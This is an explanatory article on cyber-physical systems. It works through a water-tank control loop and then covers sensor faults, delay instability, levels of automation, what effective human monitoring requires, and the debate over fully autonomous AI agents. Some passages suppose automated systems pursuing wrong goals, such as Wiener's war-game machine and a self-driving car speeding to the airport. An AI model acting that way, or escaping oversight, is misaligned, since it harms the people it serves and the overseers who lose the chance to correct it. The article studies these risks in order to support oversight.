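# Cyber-Physical Systems and the Risk of Fully Automating Dangerous Functions

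## What is a cyber-physical system, and how does it control a physical process?

In a cyber-physical system, computers measure a physical process and act on it in a continuing loop. Examples include anti-lock brakes, autopilots, insulin pumps that adjust to the wearer's blood sugar, and the equipment that balances a power grid. Because the software controls physical equipment, an error in it can burst a pipe or stop a person's heart. A common worry is about fully automated functions that can cause grave and lasting physical harm and have no independent monitoring. How justified that worry is depends a good deal on what the loop can correct.

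### Origin of the term

Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation coined the term "cyber-physical systems" around 2006, according to *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lee, 2015). In *From Vision to Reality*, a set of workshop slides, Gill (2008) defined each half of the name. "Cyber" covers computation, communication and control, which proceed in discrete logical steps, while "physical" covers natural and human-made systems, which obey the laws of physics in continuous time. Gill wanted engineers to design the two together instead of adding computers to machines as an afterthought.

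People still use the term "cyber-physical system" in different senses. *Recent Cyber-Physical-System developments and their safety & security management risk factors* (Lindhout and Reniers, 2025), which draws on 190 sources, includes online support and machine learning in its working description. That would exclude many ordinary control loops. A broader sense that includes them is more useful for questions of physical harm, since a loop can do damage without online support or machine learning.

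The idea is much older than the name. In the late 1780s James Watt began fitting steam engines with a governor, a pair of weighted balls that spun with the engine. When the engine sped up, the balls swung outward and a linkage narrowed the steam valve. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who worked on the automatic aiming of anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War, later named the general study of such systems cybernetics, from a Greek word for helmsman or governor. He also came to warn about machines that people cannot interrupt in time. Lee traces both "cyberspace" and "cyber-physical" to the same Greek root, and counts the control logic of Wiener's guns as computation even though analog circuits and mechanical parts carried it out.

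Lee argued in *Cyber-Physical Systems*, an invited conference talk, that joining computation to physical processes puts severe stress on the methods that had worked well for each alone. The idea's long history invites the suspicion that the new term is a label for attracting grants, and Lee granted that it had become a buzzword and that many of the elements were familiar.

Three other terms overlap with "cyber-physical system." An embedded system is a computer built into a product. In *Cyber-Physical Systems*, a position paper for the Austin workshop, Lee (2006) wrote that most embedded systems are closed boxes, whereas the cyber-physical systems he was describing are networked. An industrial control system is a cyber-physical system that runs plants and utilities. The US standards agency NIST classes it as operational technology, meaning the computers and networks that run physical equipment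 rather than office computing. "Internet of Things" began in 1999 as a name for tagging objects so that computers could track them, with more emphasis on connection than control. That distinction has since faded. *Cyber-Physical Systems and Internet of Things* (Greer, Burns and colleagues, 2019) compared 31 definitions of cyber-physical systems with 30 of the Internet of Things and found the recent ones largely interchangeable.

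### One loop, step by step

*Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 186 studies, divides the work of a cyber-physical system into five layers: perception, communication, computation, control and actuation. A water tank is a simple example of all five.

The tank has a floor area of 10 m² and walls 5 m high. Customers draw water from it at a rate that varies through the day, and the operator wants to keep the level at 4 m, the setpoint. A gauge measures the level, a meter measures the outflow, and a cable carries both readings to a computer, which converts them into usable figures. The controller, a few lines of software on that computer, then calculates how much water to let in and sends a command to a valve on the inlet pipe. The valve is the actuator, the device that physically carries out the command. The valve moves, the level changes, the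 gauge takes a new reading, and the cycle repeats. This is a feedback loop, in which the measured result of one action determines the next.

Write h for the level in meters. The level rises when more water enters than leaves, and the larger the floor area the slower it rises:

dh/dt = (inflow − outflow) / area

The controller follows this rule:

inflow = outflow + K × (setpoint − h)

The first term replaces the water that customers take. The second increases the inflow when the level is too low and reduces it when the level is too high. The gain, K, sets how strongly the controller responds to an error. Here K is 0.2 m²/s, so when the level is 1 m too low, the controller brings in an extra 0.2 m³ of water each second.

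Put the rule into the equation for the tank and the outflow cancels:

dh/dt = (0.2 / 10) × (4 − h) = 0.02 × (4 − h)

The level therefore moves toward 4 m at a speed proportional to its distance from 4 m, and any error shrinks exponentially, as e^(−t/50) with t in seconds. The 50 seconds, which is the area divided by the gain, is the loop's time constant. In each stretch of that length the error falls to about 37% of what it was. A tank that starts 1 m too low recovers like this:

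| Seconds after start | Level (m) | Inflow above outflow (m³/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.200 |
| 50 | 3.63 | 0.074 |
| 100 | 3.86 | 0.027 |
| 150 | 3.95 | 0.010 |
| 250 | 3.99 | 0.001 |

Open-loop control issues commands without measuring their result. A toaster, for example, heats for two minutes whatever the state of the bread. An open-loop version of the tank would set the inflow equal to the metered outflow without measuring the level. If the outflow meter read 0.01 m³/s too high, the level would climb 1 mm a second, and the tank would overflow after 1,000 seconds. With the level term restored, the same error does almost no harm, even if nobody knows about it. The level rises only until the controller's correction cancels the meter's error, and settles at 4.05 m. Feedback compensates for a leak or a worn valve in much the same way, provided the effect shows up in the level reading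 and the valve has enough range left.

### A stuck gauge

If the level gauge jams at 3.9 m while the water stands at 4 m, the controller computes a shortfall of 0.1 m and lets in 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 m³/s more than leaves. Over the tank's 10 m² area, this surplus raises the water by 2 mm each second. With a working gauge, the reading would rise with the water and the controller would reduce the surplus. Because the jammed reading stays at 3.9 m, the surplus remains constant and the water reaches the rim after 500 seconds, a little over eight minutes.

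Throughout those eight minutes, the controller's figures show a tank 10 cm short of its target and a valve open slightly wider than usual, as they would on any ordinary morning. The software has no bug and follows its rule exactly. An operator whose screen repeats the gauge reading would find nothing wrong either. The effect on the water is the same whether sabotage or rust causes the wrong reading. NIST's 2023 guide to securing operational technology lists inaccurate information reaching operators among the incidents to prepare for, whether an attacker sends it to hide a change or to provoke a wrong response.

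The jam has turned a closed loop into an open one, in which the valve command no longer depends on the level. A designer can put a separate filter between the controller and the valve to block dangerous commands, but this loop doesn't have one.

Some other faults are milder. If the gauge still moves but always reads 10 cm low, the controller brings the reading to 4 m, the true level settles at 4.1 m, and no water spills. A wrong setpoint can be worse than a broken sensor. If an operator types 5.2 m instead of 4.2 m, a well-tuned loop with perfectly working instruments drives the level toward 5.2 m as fast as it would toward any other setpoint. The tank overflows in about 90 seconds, sooner than it does with the jammed gauge. Feedback corrects only what the sensors measure, and only relative to the setpoint someone has entered.

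### Observability

The water level in the tank is hidden from the controller, which receives only a number that is supposed to track it. Engineers call a system observable if they can work out its hidden state from measurements over a period of time, the known commands, and a model of the process. Khan and colleagues describe the surroundings of cyber-physical systems as only partly observable, with noisy sensors and incomplete models. Designers therefore add state estimation, software that combines imperfect readings into a best guess. A Kalman filter, for example, uses probabilities to weight each piece of information.

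The two gauge faults differ sharply in this respect. If the gauge always reads 10 cm low, a true level of 4.1 m produces exactly the same readings and flows, second by second, as a true level of 4 m with a perfect gauge. No calculation on those data can distinguish the two cases, so the true level is unobservable. Determining it requires another source of information, such as a second gauge or a person with a dipstick.

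The controller is letting in 0.02 m³/s more than leaves the tank, so the gauge reading should rise. With a working gauge, a 10 cm shortfall would shrink to half a centimeter within 150 seconds. After 150 seconds with the jammed gauge, the reading has not changed, but the true level is 4.3 m and nearly six minutes remain before the tank overflows. The system has recorded evidence of the fault but does not act on it, because the control rule has no term that uses it.

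The same difficulty can arise in a medical system whose sensor works. *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) describes the artificial pancreas, which people with type 1 diabetes wear to regulate their blood sugar. A sensor measures glucose in the tissue under the skin, a program predicts the level 30 minutes ahead, and a pump delivers insulin to keep that future level within normal limits. In the version that supplied the paper's data, the program computes a small dose every five minutes. The wearer has to announce meals, because the sensor can't detect food that has not yet reached the blood. If the wearer eats without announcing it, the pump doesn't deliver the mealtime dose and glucose can climb dangerously high. To address this, the researchers train software to recognize an unannounced meal from the joint pattern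 of glucose and insulin over the following two hours. Only five patients had enough recorded snacks to supply the data, between 7 and 18 each, so the results illustrate the approach more than they prove it works.

### Delay and instability

Even with an accurate gauge, a control loop can fail if the readings arrive late. Suppose the tank's controller is switched on with the water at 3 m, and each reading takes 100 seconds to arrive. For the first 100 seconds, the controller acts as if the level were still 3 m and lets in its full surplus of 0.2 m³/s, which raises the water by 20 mm a second. The level passes the setpoint after 50 seconds and reaches the rim at 100 seconds, just as the controller receives the first reading that shows any rise.

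Large errors are not the only danger. Beyond a certain delay even a ripple grows. With readings that arrive τ seconds late, the error e obeys

de/dt = −0.02 × e(t − τ)

Suppose the level is swinging in a regular wave around 4 m and corrections arrive a quarter of a cycle late. The correction is then largest as the level crosses the setpoint, and it pushes the level further in the direction it is already going. According to the equation, the swings stay the same size when the delay is 78.5 seconds, which is a quarter of a full cycle of 2π/0.02, or about 314 seconds. Shorter delays let the swings die out, and below about 18 seconds the level does not swing at all. If the delay is longer than 78.5 seconds, each swing is larger than the last, until the tank overflows or runs dry.

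A stronger response makes this worse. Doubling the gain to 0.4 m²/s makes the healthy loop correct errors twice as fast, with a time constant of 25 seconds, but reduces the delay it can tolerate to 39 seconds. Engineers have struggled with this trade-off since the age of steam, when some governors made their engines repeatedly speed up and slow down. In 1868 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell worked out mathematically the conditions under which a governor would settle. Khan and colleagues describe a modern example, a small drone designed to hold a height of 10 m using a noisy pressure sensor. If its designers filter the readings badly or choose the wrong gains, the drone bobs around the target height instead of settling on it.

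### Why software and physics are hard to join

The tank's delays could come from a long pipe or a slow float, but in many cyber-physical systems much of the delay comes from the computers. Lee's central complaint is that ordinary programming gives engineers very little control over this delay. Lee wrote in 2006 that in the physical world time passes regardless and many things happen at once, and that the abstractions people use to build software include neither property. In C, which was the most used language for this work when Lee returned to the subject in 2015, a programmer cannot specify that a valve must move 42 milliseconds after a signal. A C program counts as correct if it produces the right values, however long it takes. Two processors can both run the same program correctly but take different amounts of time, and so make the same machine behave differently.

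The timing of an aircraft's flight-control software depends on the chip that runs it, so certifying the software alone is not enough. Changing the chip would mean repeating an expensive certification. According to Lee, manufacturers such as Boeing and Airbus therefore stockpile enough microprocessors for a plane's whole production run, which may last 50 years.

Concurrent tasks can also run in the wrong order. Lee imagines one task that must switch a motor on within 21 milliseconds and another that must switch it off within 42. Both can meet their deadlines, but if the second task runs first, the motor stays on.

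Recent measurements suggest that the problem persists. In *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca*, Teper, Lin and colleagues (2026), including Lee, tested ROS 2, a popular framework for connecting the software parts of a robot. They ran the same self-driving benchmark twenty times, for a minute each, and measured how long a reading from the laser sensor took to become a control command. After the start-up phase, the average delay in a run ranged from 2.8 to 87.4 milliseconds. A car at 30 meters a second travels about two and a half meters in the difference between those two delays. Two timers in the chain each fired every 100 milliseconds, and the gap between them depended on how quickly each part of the program started. The order of messages also varied. The planning component received six streams of data, and for three of the fifteen pairs of streams, the usual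 order in one run was the reverse of the usual order in another.

The benchmark used dummy arithmetic instead of real driving software and did not control a vehicle. But Teper and colleagues also describe an earlier study of a real self-driving program, which found that messages could arrive out of order. A car that processes "reverse" before it has finished "stop" may try to reverse while still moving at high speed.

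Their remedy runs the same code under a coordinating program that fixes the order of events in advance. With this program, the average delay was about 101 milliseconds in every run, longer than any of the averages without it. A longer but consistent delay can be better for control, because an engineer can allow for a known delay when choosing the gain, as in the calculation for the tank. If the delay changes each time the machine starts, the engineer has to design for the worst case or hope it doesn't occur.

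Better timing would still leave physical uncertainty. Chips overheat, stray particles flip bits in memory, and no mechanical system behaves exactly as its equation predicts. Lee therefore argues that when an engineer calls a system stable, the claim is strictly about a model, and it applies to the real system only as far as the model is accurate. The tank's figures of 50 seconds and 78.5 seconds come from an equation in which the valve responds immediately and passes exactly the commanded flow. If the real valve lets in twice the intended surplus, the tolerable delay is halved, as it would be if the gain were doubled.

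Engineers respond by building in margins. Lee's standard requires them to prove that the model is stable and that it stays stable when its parameters vary within reason. Such a proof covers a gain or a floor area somewhat different from the one in the drawings. It does not cover the jammed gauge, because the controller's equation then no longer includes the true level, and allowing for variation in the other numbers cannot restore it.

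## When is a dangerous function fully automated, and what counts as monitoring it?

A function is fully automated when its whole control loop, from measurement to physical action, runs without a person's decision. Filling the water tank is fully automated, because its control loop runs even when no operator is in the building. The waterworks as a whole is only partly automated, because a person still chooses the setpoint and calls out the repair crew. Most real machines combine automated and manual functions, so it is more useful to ask which functions are automated than whether the whole machine is.

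The functions of most concern are dangerous ones, in which one wrong action or omission can cause severe physical harm that is hard to reverse. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), separates the functions of weapons in the same way. A person may remotely control an armed drone's targeting while software flies it. Another weapon may choose and attack targets automatically although its other functions are not autonomous.

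### Levels and stages of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out the best-known scale of automation in a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The scale has ten levels. In the version most often reproduced, the person does everything at level 1. The computer lists the options at level 2, narrows them down at level 3, and recommends one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 upward the computer acts without waiting for approval or a veto. It always reports the action afterward at level 7, reports only on request at level 8, and reports only when its program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

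A person is in the loop at levels 1 to 5, because nothing happens without that person's approval. At level 6 the person is on the loop, able to watch and to stop an action that will otherwise go ahead. At level 10 the person is out of the loop. Levels 7 to 9 are harder to place, because they concern what the computer reports after acting, and a report helps only if the operator can still stop or reverse the action. For example, an operator can close a valve after learning that it has begun to open, but usually can't call back a missile that has left its launcher.

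A function is fully automated from level 6 upward, because it runs to completion if the person does nothing. It can therefore be fully automated and still be monitored, as it is when a person is on the loop.

Switching on a machine is too general a decision to put a person in the loop. The ICRC points out that the user who activates an autonomous weapon does not know the specific target, or exactly when and where the attack will happen. Much the same applies to the role that *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) calls human in command, in which people set goals and safety limits and the machine works within them. The paper recommends different arrangements for different functions of the same infrastructure. An automated system can balance a power grid within milliseconds with people out of the loop if it has built-in safeguards, but it should wait for a person's approval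 before restoring service after a failure.

A single level of automation may leave out much of how a function works. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided functions into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding, and acting. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment in which twelve professional pilots flew a simulator that automated only the targeting. In one condition the computer located and identified the target and the pilot released the weapon. In another the computer also released the weapon, without any input from the pilot, who still did the tracking and monitoring tasks by hand. The most dangerous function was then fully automated even though a pilot was at the controls. Pilots tracked less accurately when they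 also had to do the targeting themselves, so automating one function affected their performance of another.

### The conditions of monitoring

Monitoring means watching a function independently of its controller, with the information, time and authority to intervene. A person or a second machine can do it. According to the ICRC, a human supervisor needs situational awareness, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for intervening, such as a communication link or physical controls. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that situational awareness requires the relevant information to be available and the supervisor to notice it and interpret it correctly. The paper uses "oversight" to mean watching and intervening together.

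The supervisor has to have a source of information independent of the controller's. If the tank's gauge jammed and the operator's screen only repeated its reading, both the operator and the controller would be misled. Independence is a matter of degree, since a second gauge of the same make on the same rusty fitting might jam on the same day.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that supervisors can be ignorant of some aspects of a situation and still know enough to reduce the risk. The tank operator needs to know that 4.5 m is too high and which valve to close, but not the value of the gain. The paper also requires supervisors to intend to reduce the risk and to have self-control, which includes being able to keep their attention on the task. It is hard to guarantee attention by assigning someone to watch a screen. The FAA's design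 standard *Automation* warns that users cannot passively maintain awareness of a system's state, and calls for giving them meaningful tasks.

A supervisor with authority to intervene also needs a control that works. Sterz and colleagues exclude the "mere observer" and anyone who has only "pseudo-options," such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the supervisor's decisions. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one. The experiment measured how participants saw their own role, so it doesn't show how well they would have intervened.

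Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) applies a similar test to alarms. Under its *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an alarm that a company relies on to prevent a major accident must include the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the equipment that carries out the response. An alarm would fail this test if the operator had no way to act on it, such as a valve to close. HSE's *Control systems* counts operators as part of the safety system if they have to act, and says they are typically assumed to fail to act correctly one time in ten, even in a well-designed system.

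### Enough time

The time condition can be written as an inequality:

detection + decision + action < time to harm

Detection lasts from the fault until the monitor registers it. Decision covers working out what is wrong and choosing a response. Action continues until the response has taken physical effect, so it includes the seconds a valve needs to close. Time to harm runs from the fault to the point after which nobody can prevent its damage. Engineers in the process industries use a similar measure, which EEMUA's glossary calls *process safety time*. It is the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not operate.

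Suppose the tank has a separate float switch that sounds an alarm at 4.5 m. The operator needs 60 seconds to work out what is wrong and another 90 to reach the inlet valve and close it. Suppose, for comparison, that a chemical vessel bursts four seconds after its cooling fails. The response times below are illustrative, and all figures are in seconds.

| Fault and monitor | Detection | Decision | Action | Total | Time to harm |
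|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jammed gauge, operator, alarm at 4.5 m | 250 | 60 | 90 | 400 | 500 |
| Jammed gauge, operator, alarm at 4.8 m | 400 | 60 | 90 | 550 | 500 |
| Setpoint mistyped as 5.2 m, operator, alarm at 4.5 m | 27 | 60 | 90 | 177 | 90 |
| Chemical vessel, operator | 1 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Chemical vessel, automatic shutdown | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |

The operator needs 150 seconds to prevent the overflow. That is possible in the first case but not in the second, where the higher alarm leaves only 100 of the 500 seconds. With the mistyped setpoint, the tank overflows in 90 seconds, so even an immediate alarm would come too late. Time to harm depends on the fault as well as the equipment, so a supervisor who can handle one fault may be unable to handle another. If the jammed gauge is the only source of information, the operator may never detect the fault, and extra time does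 not help.

No realistic amount of training would make an operator dependable in the four-second case. An automatic shutdown can be fast enough, but its total response time must be checked against the same limit. PTQ (2025), a refining trade magazine, advises engineers to add up the delays of the sensor, the logic, the signal and the final element, such as a valve.

Designers can also lengthen the time to harm. Suppose the valve can never let in more than 0.03 m³/s above the outflow. The mistyped setpoint then takes 333 seconds to overflow the tank. The alarm sounds at 167 seconds, and the operator closes the valve at 317, about 16 seconds before the overflow. The limit also slows recovery from a low level. A tank that starts 1 m low takes about 280 seconds to come within 15 cm of the setpoint, instead of 95.

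Nuclear engineers have formal rules for this kind of decision. A US standard, ANS 58.8, sets time criteria for whether an operator may perform a safety action or equipment must perform it automatically. According to GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, the standard also helps determine when a design change can remove the need for automatic action. For manual actions after a fire, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wants timed demonstrations in which staff carry out the steps as far as possible. Estimates of the time available and the time needed can both be wrong, and a calculated margin of 16 seconds could easily disappear if the operator has to look for a flashlight. When the NRC consulted on relying on operators to take such actions, some of the comments asked for more guidance on this uncertainty.

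### When stopping is safe

Intervention also requires a safe action to take. Engineers look for a safe state, a condition in which the process can do no serious harm. A stamping press has an obvious one, with the ram stopped and its energy shut off. The press can't crush anyone's hand then and can stay that way indefinitely, so its designers can make it stop whenever a sensor gives a doubtful reading.

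The ICRC notes that an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Handing control to the pilot is no substitute for a safe state, because the handover can be catastrophic if the pilot doesn't know what the aircraft is doing. The nearest safe state is on the ground, and something has to keep flying the aircraft until it gets there. Air traffic control has the same problem on a larger scale. Gaube and colleagues describe basic backup systems that provide just enough functionality for all aircraft to land safely if the main system becomes unusable. A self-driving car can stop, but stopping immediately on a busy highway may cause a crash.

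The parts of a power grid have safe states, but the grid as a whole does not. Disconnecting an overloaded line protects that line, but its current moves to other lines and may overload them. Disconnecting everything would protect the equipment but leave hospitals and water pumps without their normal power supply.

Some safe states must be actively maintained. US nuclear regulations in the eCFR, the online federal code, refer to the capability to shut down a reactor "and maintain it in a safe shutdown condition." Radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so the reactor still needs cooling. The tank has a similar problem, because closing the inlet prevents an overflow but customers keep drawing water until the tank runs dry.

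Needless stops can be costly too, especially when restarting is slow. PTQ describes a refinery steam plant whose engineers used simulations to design a delayed shutdown at a lower trip setting. The delay gave the ordinary controls time to recover from a less severe failure, while the safety system remained robust. In terms of the inequality, the engineers used some of the spare time to avoid an unnecessary shutdown.

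### Five hard cases

The definitions give the following results for five cases that are harder to classify than the tank. The insulin pump appears twice because it performs two functions.

| Case | Fully automated? | Monitored? |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag | Yes | Not by a person during a crash; self-tests check it beforehand |
| Insulin pump, background dose | Yes | By the wearer when awake, much less during sleep |
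| Insulin pump, mealtime dose | No | By the wearer, who orders the dose |
| Reactor emergency shutdown | Yes | By control-room operators, if the accident is slow enough |
| Landmine | Yes | No |
| Person who approves every recommendation unread | In effect, yes | No |

An airbag has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second, so no one can supervise it in a crash. Its electronics test themselves during ordinary driving and turn on a warning lamp if they find a fault. The driver may then have years to get the fault repaired before a crash. A person can monitor whether the airbag is ready to work, but can't stop it from firing wrongly. Many designs use a second sensor to prevent that, and the bag inflates only if both sensors detect a crash.

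Whether an automatic insulin pump is fully automated, and what counts as monitoring it, changes over the course of a day. The pump adjusts the background dose itself, often while the wearer sleeps. At meals, the wearer of the system that Ngabonziza and colleagues studied uses a dose calculator and then commands the pump to deliver the result. The system allows a correction of at most 2 units to that dose. Gaube and colleagues describe wearers comparing the device's figures with symptoms such as shakiness or sweating, checking with a fingerstick blood test, and switching the automation off if necessary. Neither the symptoms nor the blood test depends on the sensor. Low blood sugar often takes tens of minutes to develop, so an alert wearer has time to respond.

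A sleeping wearer depends mainly on alarms, which use the same sensor as the controller. If the sensor reads too high, the pump may deliver too much insulin while the low-sugar alarm stays silent. A parent who checks the reading on a phone sees the same wrong number. Leaving the pump off isn't safe for long, because a person with type 1 diabetes who goes without insulin can develop a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood.

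A reactor's emergency shutdown system inserts control rods into the core when instruments detect dangerous conditions. The shutdown is fully automated, and it also monitors the ordinary control of the reactor. Operators watch the shutdown system and can trigger it by hand if it fails to act. They can be effective monitors in accidents that leave minutes for a manual response, but not in the fastest ones.

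The landmine requires the least technology. A simple pressure mine contains no computer, so it is not a cyber-physical system, but it goes from measurement to physical action without a person's decision. The ICRC cites a description of mines as "rudimentary autonomous weapon systems" and notes that a mine can be highly reliable, detonating every time something heavy enough presses on it, even though nobody knows who will step on it or when. The people who laid it usually cannot see the victim or stop the explosion. Some mines destroy themselves after a set period, which limits how long they are dangerous but does not protect anyone who steps on one before then.

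A person who approves every recommendation without reading it is formally in the loop, at level 5. Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, this person has the power to refuse but lacks the knowledge to use it, so the approval does little more than delay an automated function. Diligence may not fix this. If recommendations arrive every ten seconds and each takes a minute to check, nobody could check them all. A manager could find out how much the approvals are worth by disconnecting the machinery, inserting some plainly wrong recommendations, and counting how many the person rejects.

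A system that needs a person's approval for each action still differs from full automation in practice, because it stops acting when that person goes home. This is a useful safeguard on a stamping press, but a missing approval could cause an accident on equipment that has to keep running to prevent harm, such as a reactor's cooling pumps.

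## Why is full automation without monitoring said to be where danger arises?

The claim that danger arises when a dangerous function runs by itself, with nothing independent watching it, draws on more careful arguments by Norbert Wiener and Thomas Dietterich. In 1960 Wiener published a warning about machines that people cannot interrupt in time. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, has made a related argument about artificial intelligence since 2014.

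### Wiener on machines too fast to stop

Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960) disputes the common assumption that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. His counterexample was a checkers-playing machine developed at IBM, which reviewed past games and adjusted how much weight it gave to factors such as captured pieces and mobility. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

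Wiener considered the difference in speed between people and machines one of the chief causes of danger. People may be able to understand everything a machine does, but too late to act, just as a car may hit a wall before its driver can react. A stop button doesn't help someone who has no way of knowing when to press it. Wiener compared this lack of feedback to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which patients' muscles work but they can't feel where their limbs are and so can't stand up.

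In some of his examples, the harm builds slowly. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner by making six months' worth of unsalable bottles before the owner realizes production should have stopped. In others, the machine has the wrong goal. A machine that learns to fight a nuclear war would have to train on war games, because fighting enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win by those rules in a way that destroys the country.

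Wiener concluded that if a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the information to intervene, they should be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really want. He did not ask for a monitor on every machine. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he described the danger as essentially "intellectual laziness" about what people can leave to machines.

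Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In the part of the reply reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them. The danger in the bottle factory comes from a machine carrying out its instructions exactly, so Samuel's argument against the fear of a rebellious machine does not remove it. Samuel also made an exception for "an infrequent case of malfunctioning," and a single malfunction in a dangerous function may be enough to cause harm.

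### Dietterich on autonomy

At a September 2015 conference held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, Dietterich said the danger of AI was "not so much in the artificial intelligence itself, but in the autonomy," according to FedScoop's *Why AI's future is risky (but not scary)* (2015). He added that people should never create fully autonomous systems, which he defined as systems they have no control over. The advice is hard to dispute under that definition, but it leaves open how much control is enough.

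Notes by the charity evaluator GiveWell from an interview the year before, *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), give more practical guidance. Dietterich says decisions are ideal for automation when they have to be made quickly and machines make them better than people do. Giving a machine autonomy over slower decisions has less benefit. Even factory robots may not need to reason autonomously, because building machines with a fixed set of goals is more efficient. Dietterich also describes mixed autonomy, in which a machine acts by itself but consults a person about difficult decisions. The main challenge is making sure the machine can identify which decisions are difficult.

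Speed and relative skill both concern the benefits of automation, and neither accounts for how much damage a wrong decision could do. They also favor automating the fast decisions that a human supervisor has the least time to check. A reactor's emergency shutdown would qualify for automation, and so would a missile launch if its designers believed a computer could recognize an attack better than an officer could. Dietterich did see that the same technology could be good or bad depending on who held it. He thought autonomous drones might follow military rules of engagement more consistently than human-operated drones, but criminals who got hold of them would set their own rules.

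*Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015), which Dietterich wrote with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, considers computers with access to dangerous resources, such as large weapons systems or devices that can synthesize biologically active molecules. It says that relying on any computer to control these is risky, but that a system without "careful human oversight and failsafe mechanisms" could be especially dangerous, even if it was not particularly intelligent. Of all Dietterich's statements, this one is closest to the claim that danger arises from full automation without monitoring, though it treats the lack of oversight as adding to an existing risk and calls for automatic safeguards as well as people. In a video for Communications of the ACM, Dietterich contrasted a phone assistant that gives the wrong start time for a movie with a surgical robot that kills the patient.

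### The debate over fully autonomous agents

The argument has revived with software agents, programs that break a goal into steps and carry them out without direct human intervention. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank these agents on five levels in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. At the lowest level, the AI model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Over the next three levels, the model first chooses between paths, then also picks tools and decides how to use them, and then also controls which steps to take and when to stop. At the top level, the only one they call fully autonomous, it writes and runs new code. They argue that the risk to people rises as users give up control, and that agents under partial human control offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

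They reviewed products, marketing and research, sorting the evidence by values such as privacy and safety, but give no accident rates for the different levels of autonomy. They find no clear benefit in full autonomy, although their analysis suggests that more autonomous agents could be more helpful and efficient. They also describe a 1980 incident in which US warning computers falsely reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The incident shows the value of an independent check, but it is weaker evidence about autonomous systems because people still controlled the weapons.

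Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, also oppose full autonomy but define it differently. On their scale, a level 1 system achieves objectives that people set, a level 2 system adapts to changes around it, and a level 3 system develops its own objectives. They call an AI fully autonomous if it is at level 3 and has no responsible human oversight. They reject any time limit on the ban because some of their reasons for it would always apply.

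Adewumi and colleagues name some advocates of full autonomy. Liu and colleagues called for fully autonomous AI in 2023, and Riesen made a moral case in 2022 for fully autonomous weapons that reliably obey the laws of war. Adewumi and colleagues reply that Riesen doesn't explain whose laws the weapons would follow or how anyone would verify their reliability. Mitchell and colleagues mention two more arguments for full autonomy: it could help people understand human intelligence, and strong AI could counterbalance human error.

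Neither the water tank nor a landmine is fully autonomous under either paper's definition, since neither writes code or sets its own objectives, but both can do harm with nobody watching. The debate over agents therefore covers a much narrower class of machines than those with fully automated functions, and someone can oppose a ban on autonomous agents and, without contradiction, want an overflow alarm on the tank.

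### Faults and wrong goals

The warnings about unmonitored automation share an argument with four premises:

1. Any controller's measurements, model or goal can be wrong.
2. The controller's own feedback cannot correct a failed sensor or a wrong goal.
3. In a dangerous function, the uncorrected error causes severe and lasting harm.
4. During operation, only an independent monitor can catch the error.

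If all four are true, removing the monitor turns an ordinary fault into a disaster.

The first premise looks too sweeping for simple devices. Wiener pointed out that tic-tac-toe has so few moves that a player can consider every possibility, whereas nobody had a complete theory of chess, war or business. Some safety devices are also simple enough that their designers can work through everything the device might do, prove it safe and let it run unmonitored. Dietterich and Horvitz note that engineers carefully test and validate even complicated software, such as that in autopilots and spacecraft, though they find it harder to guarantee the behavior of systems that learn from data.

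A proof covers the design but doesn't stop a spring from rusting, which is why people inspect safety valves that they otherwise leave alone. Small chances also add up. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, apply a standard formula. If each action has an independent chance p of causing an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one loss in N actions is

1 − (1 − p)^N

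If a controller issues one command a second, or about 31.5 million a year, and one command in a billion is disastrous, the chance of a disaster is about 3% a year. A thousand such controllers would together cause about 32 disasters a year. An automated controller can issue a disastrous command, but some devices fail so rarely that a monitor would have almost nothing to catch.

The stuck gauge illustrates the second premise. A better controller could check itself, for example by comparing two gauges, but this works only because the second gauge is an independent source of information.

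Wrong goals are harder to detect, because a controller measures its success against the goal. Dietterich and Horvitz imagine a self-driving car that is told to reach the airport as quickly as possible and drives at 125 mph. They want AI systems to reason about what people intend and to stop and ask when necessary. A system that did this well would correct some wrong goals without a monitor. But it would have to recognize when it was unsure, which is the same challenge Dietterich had identified in mixed autonomy.

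### Do smarter machines have goals of their own?

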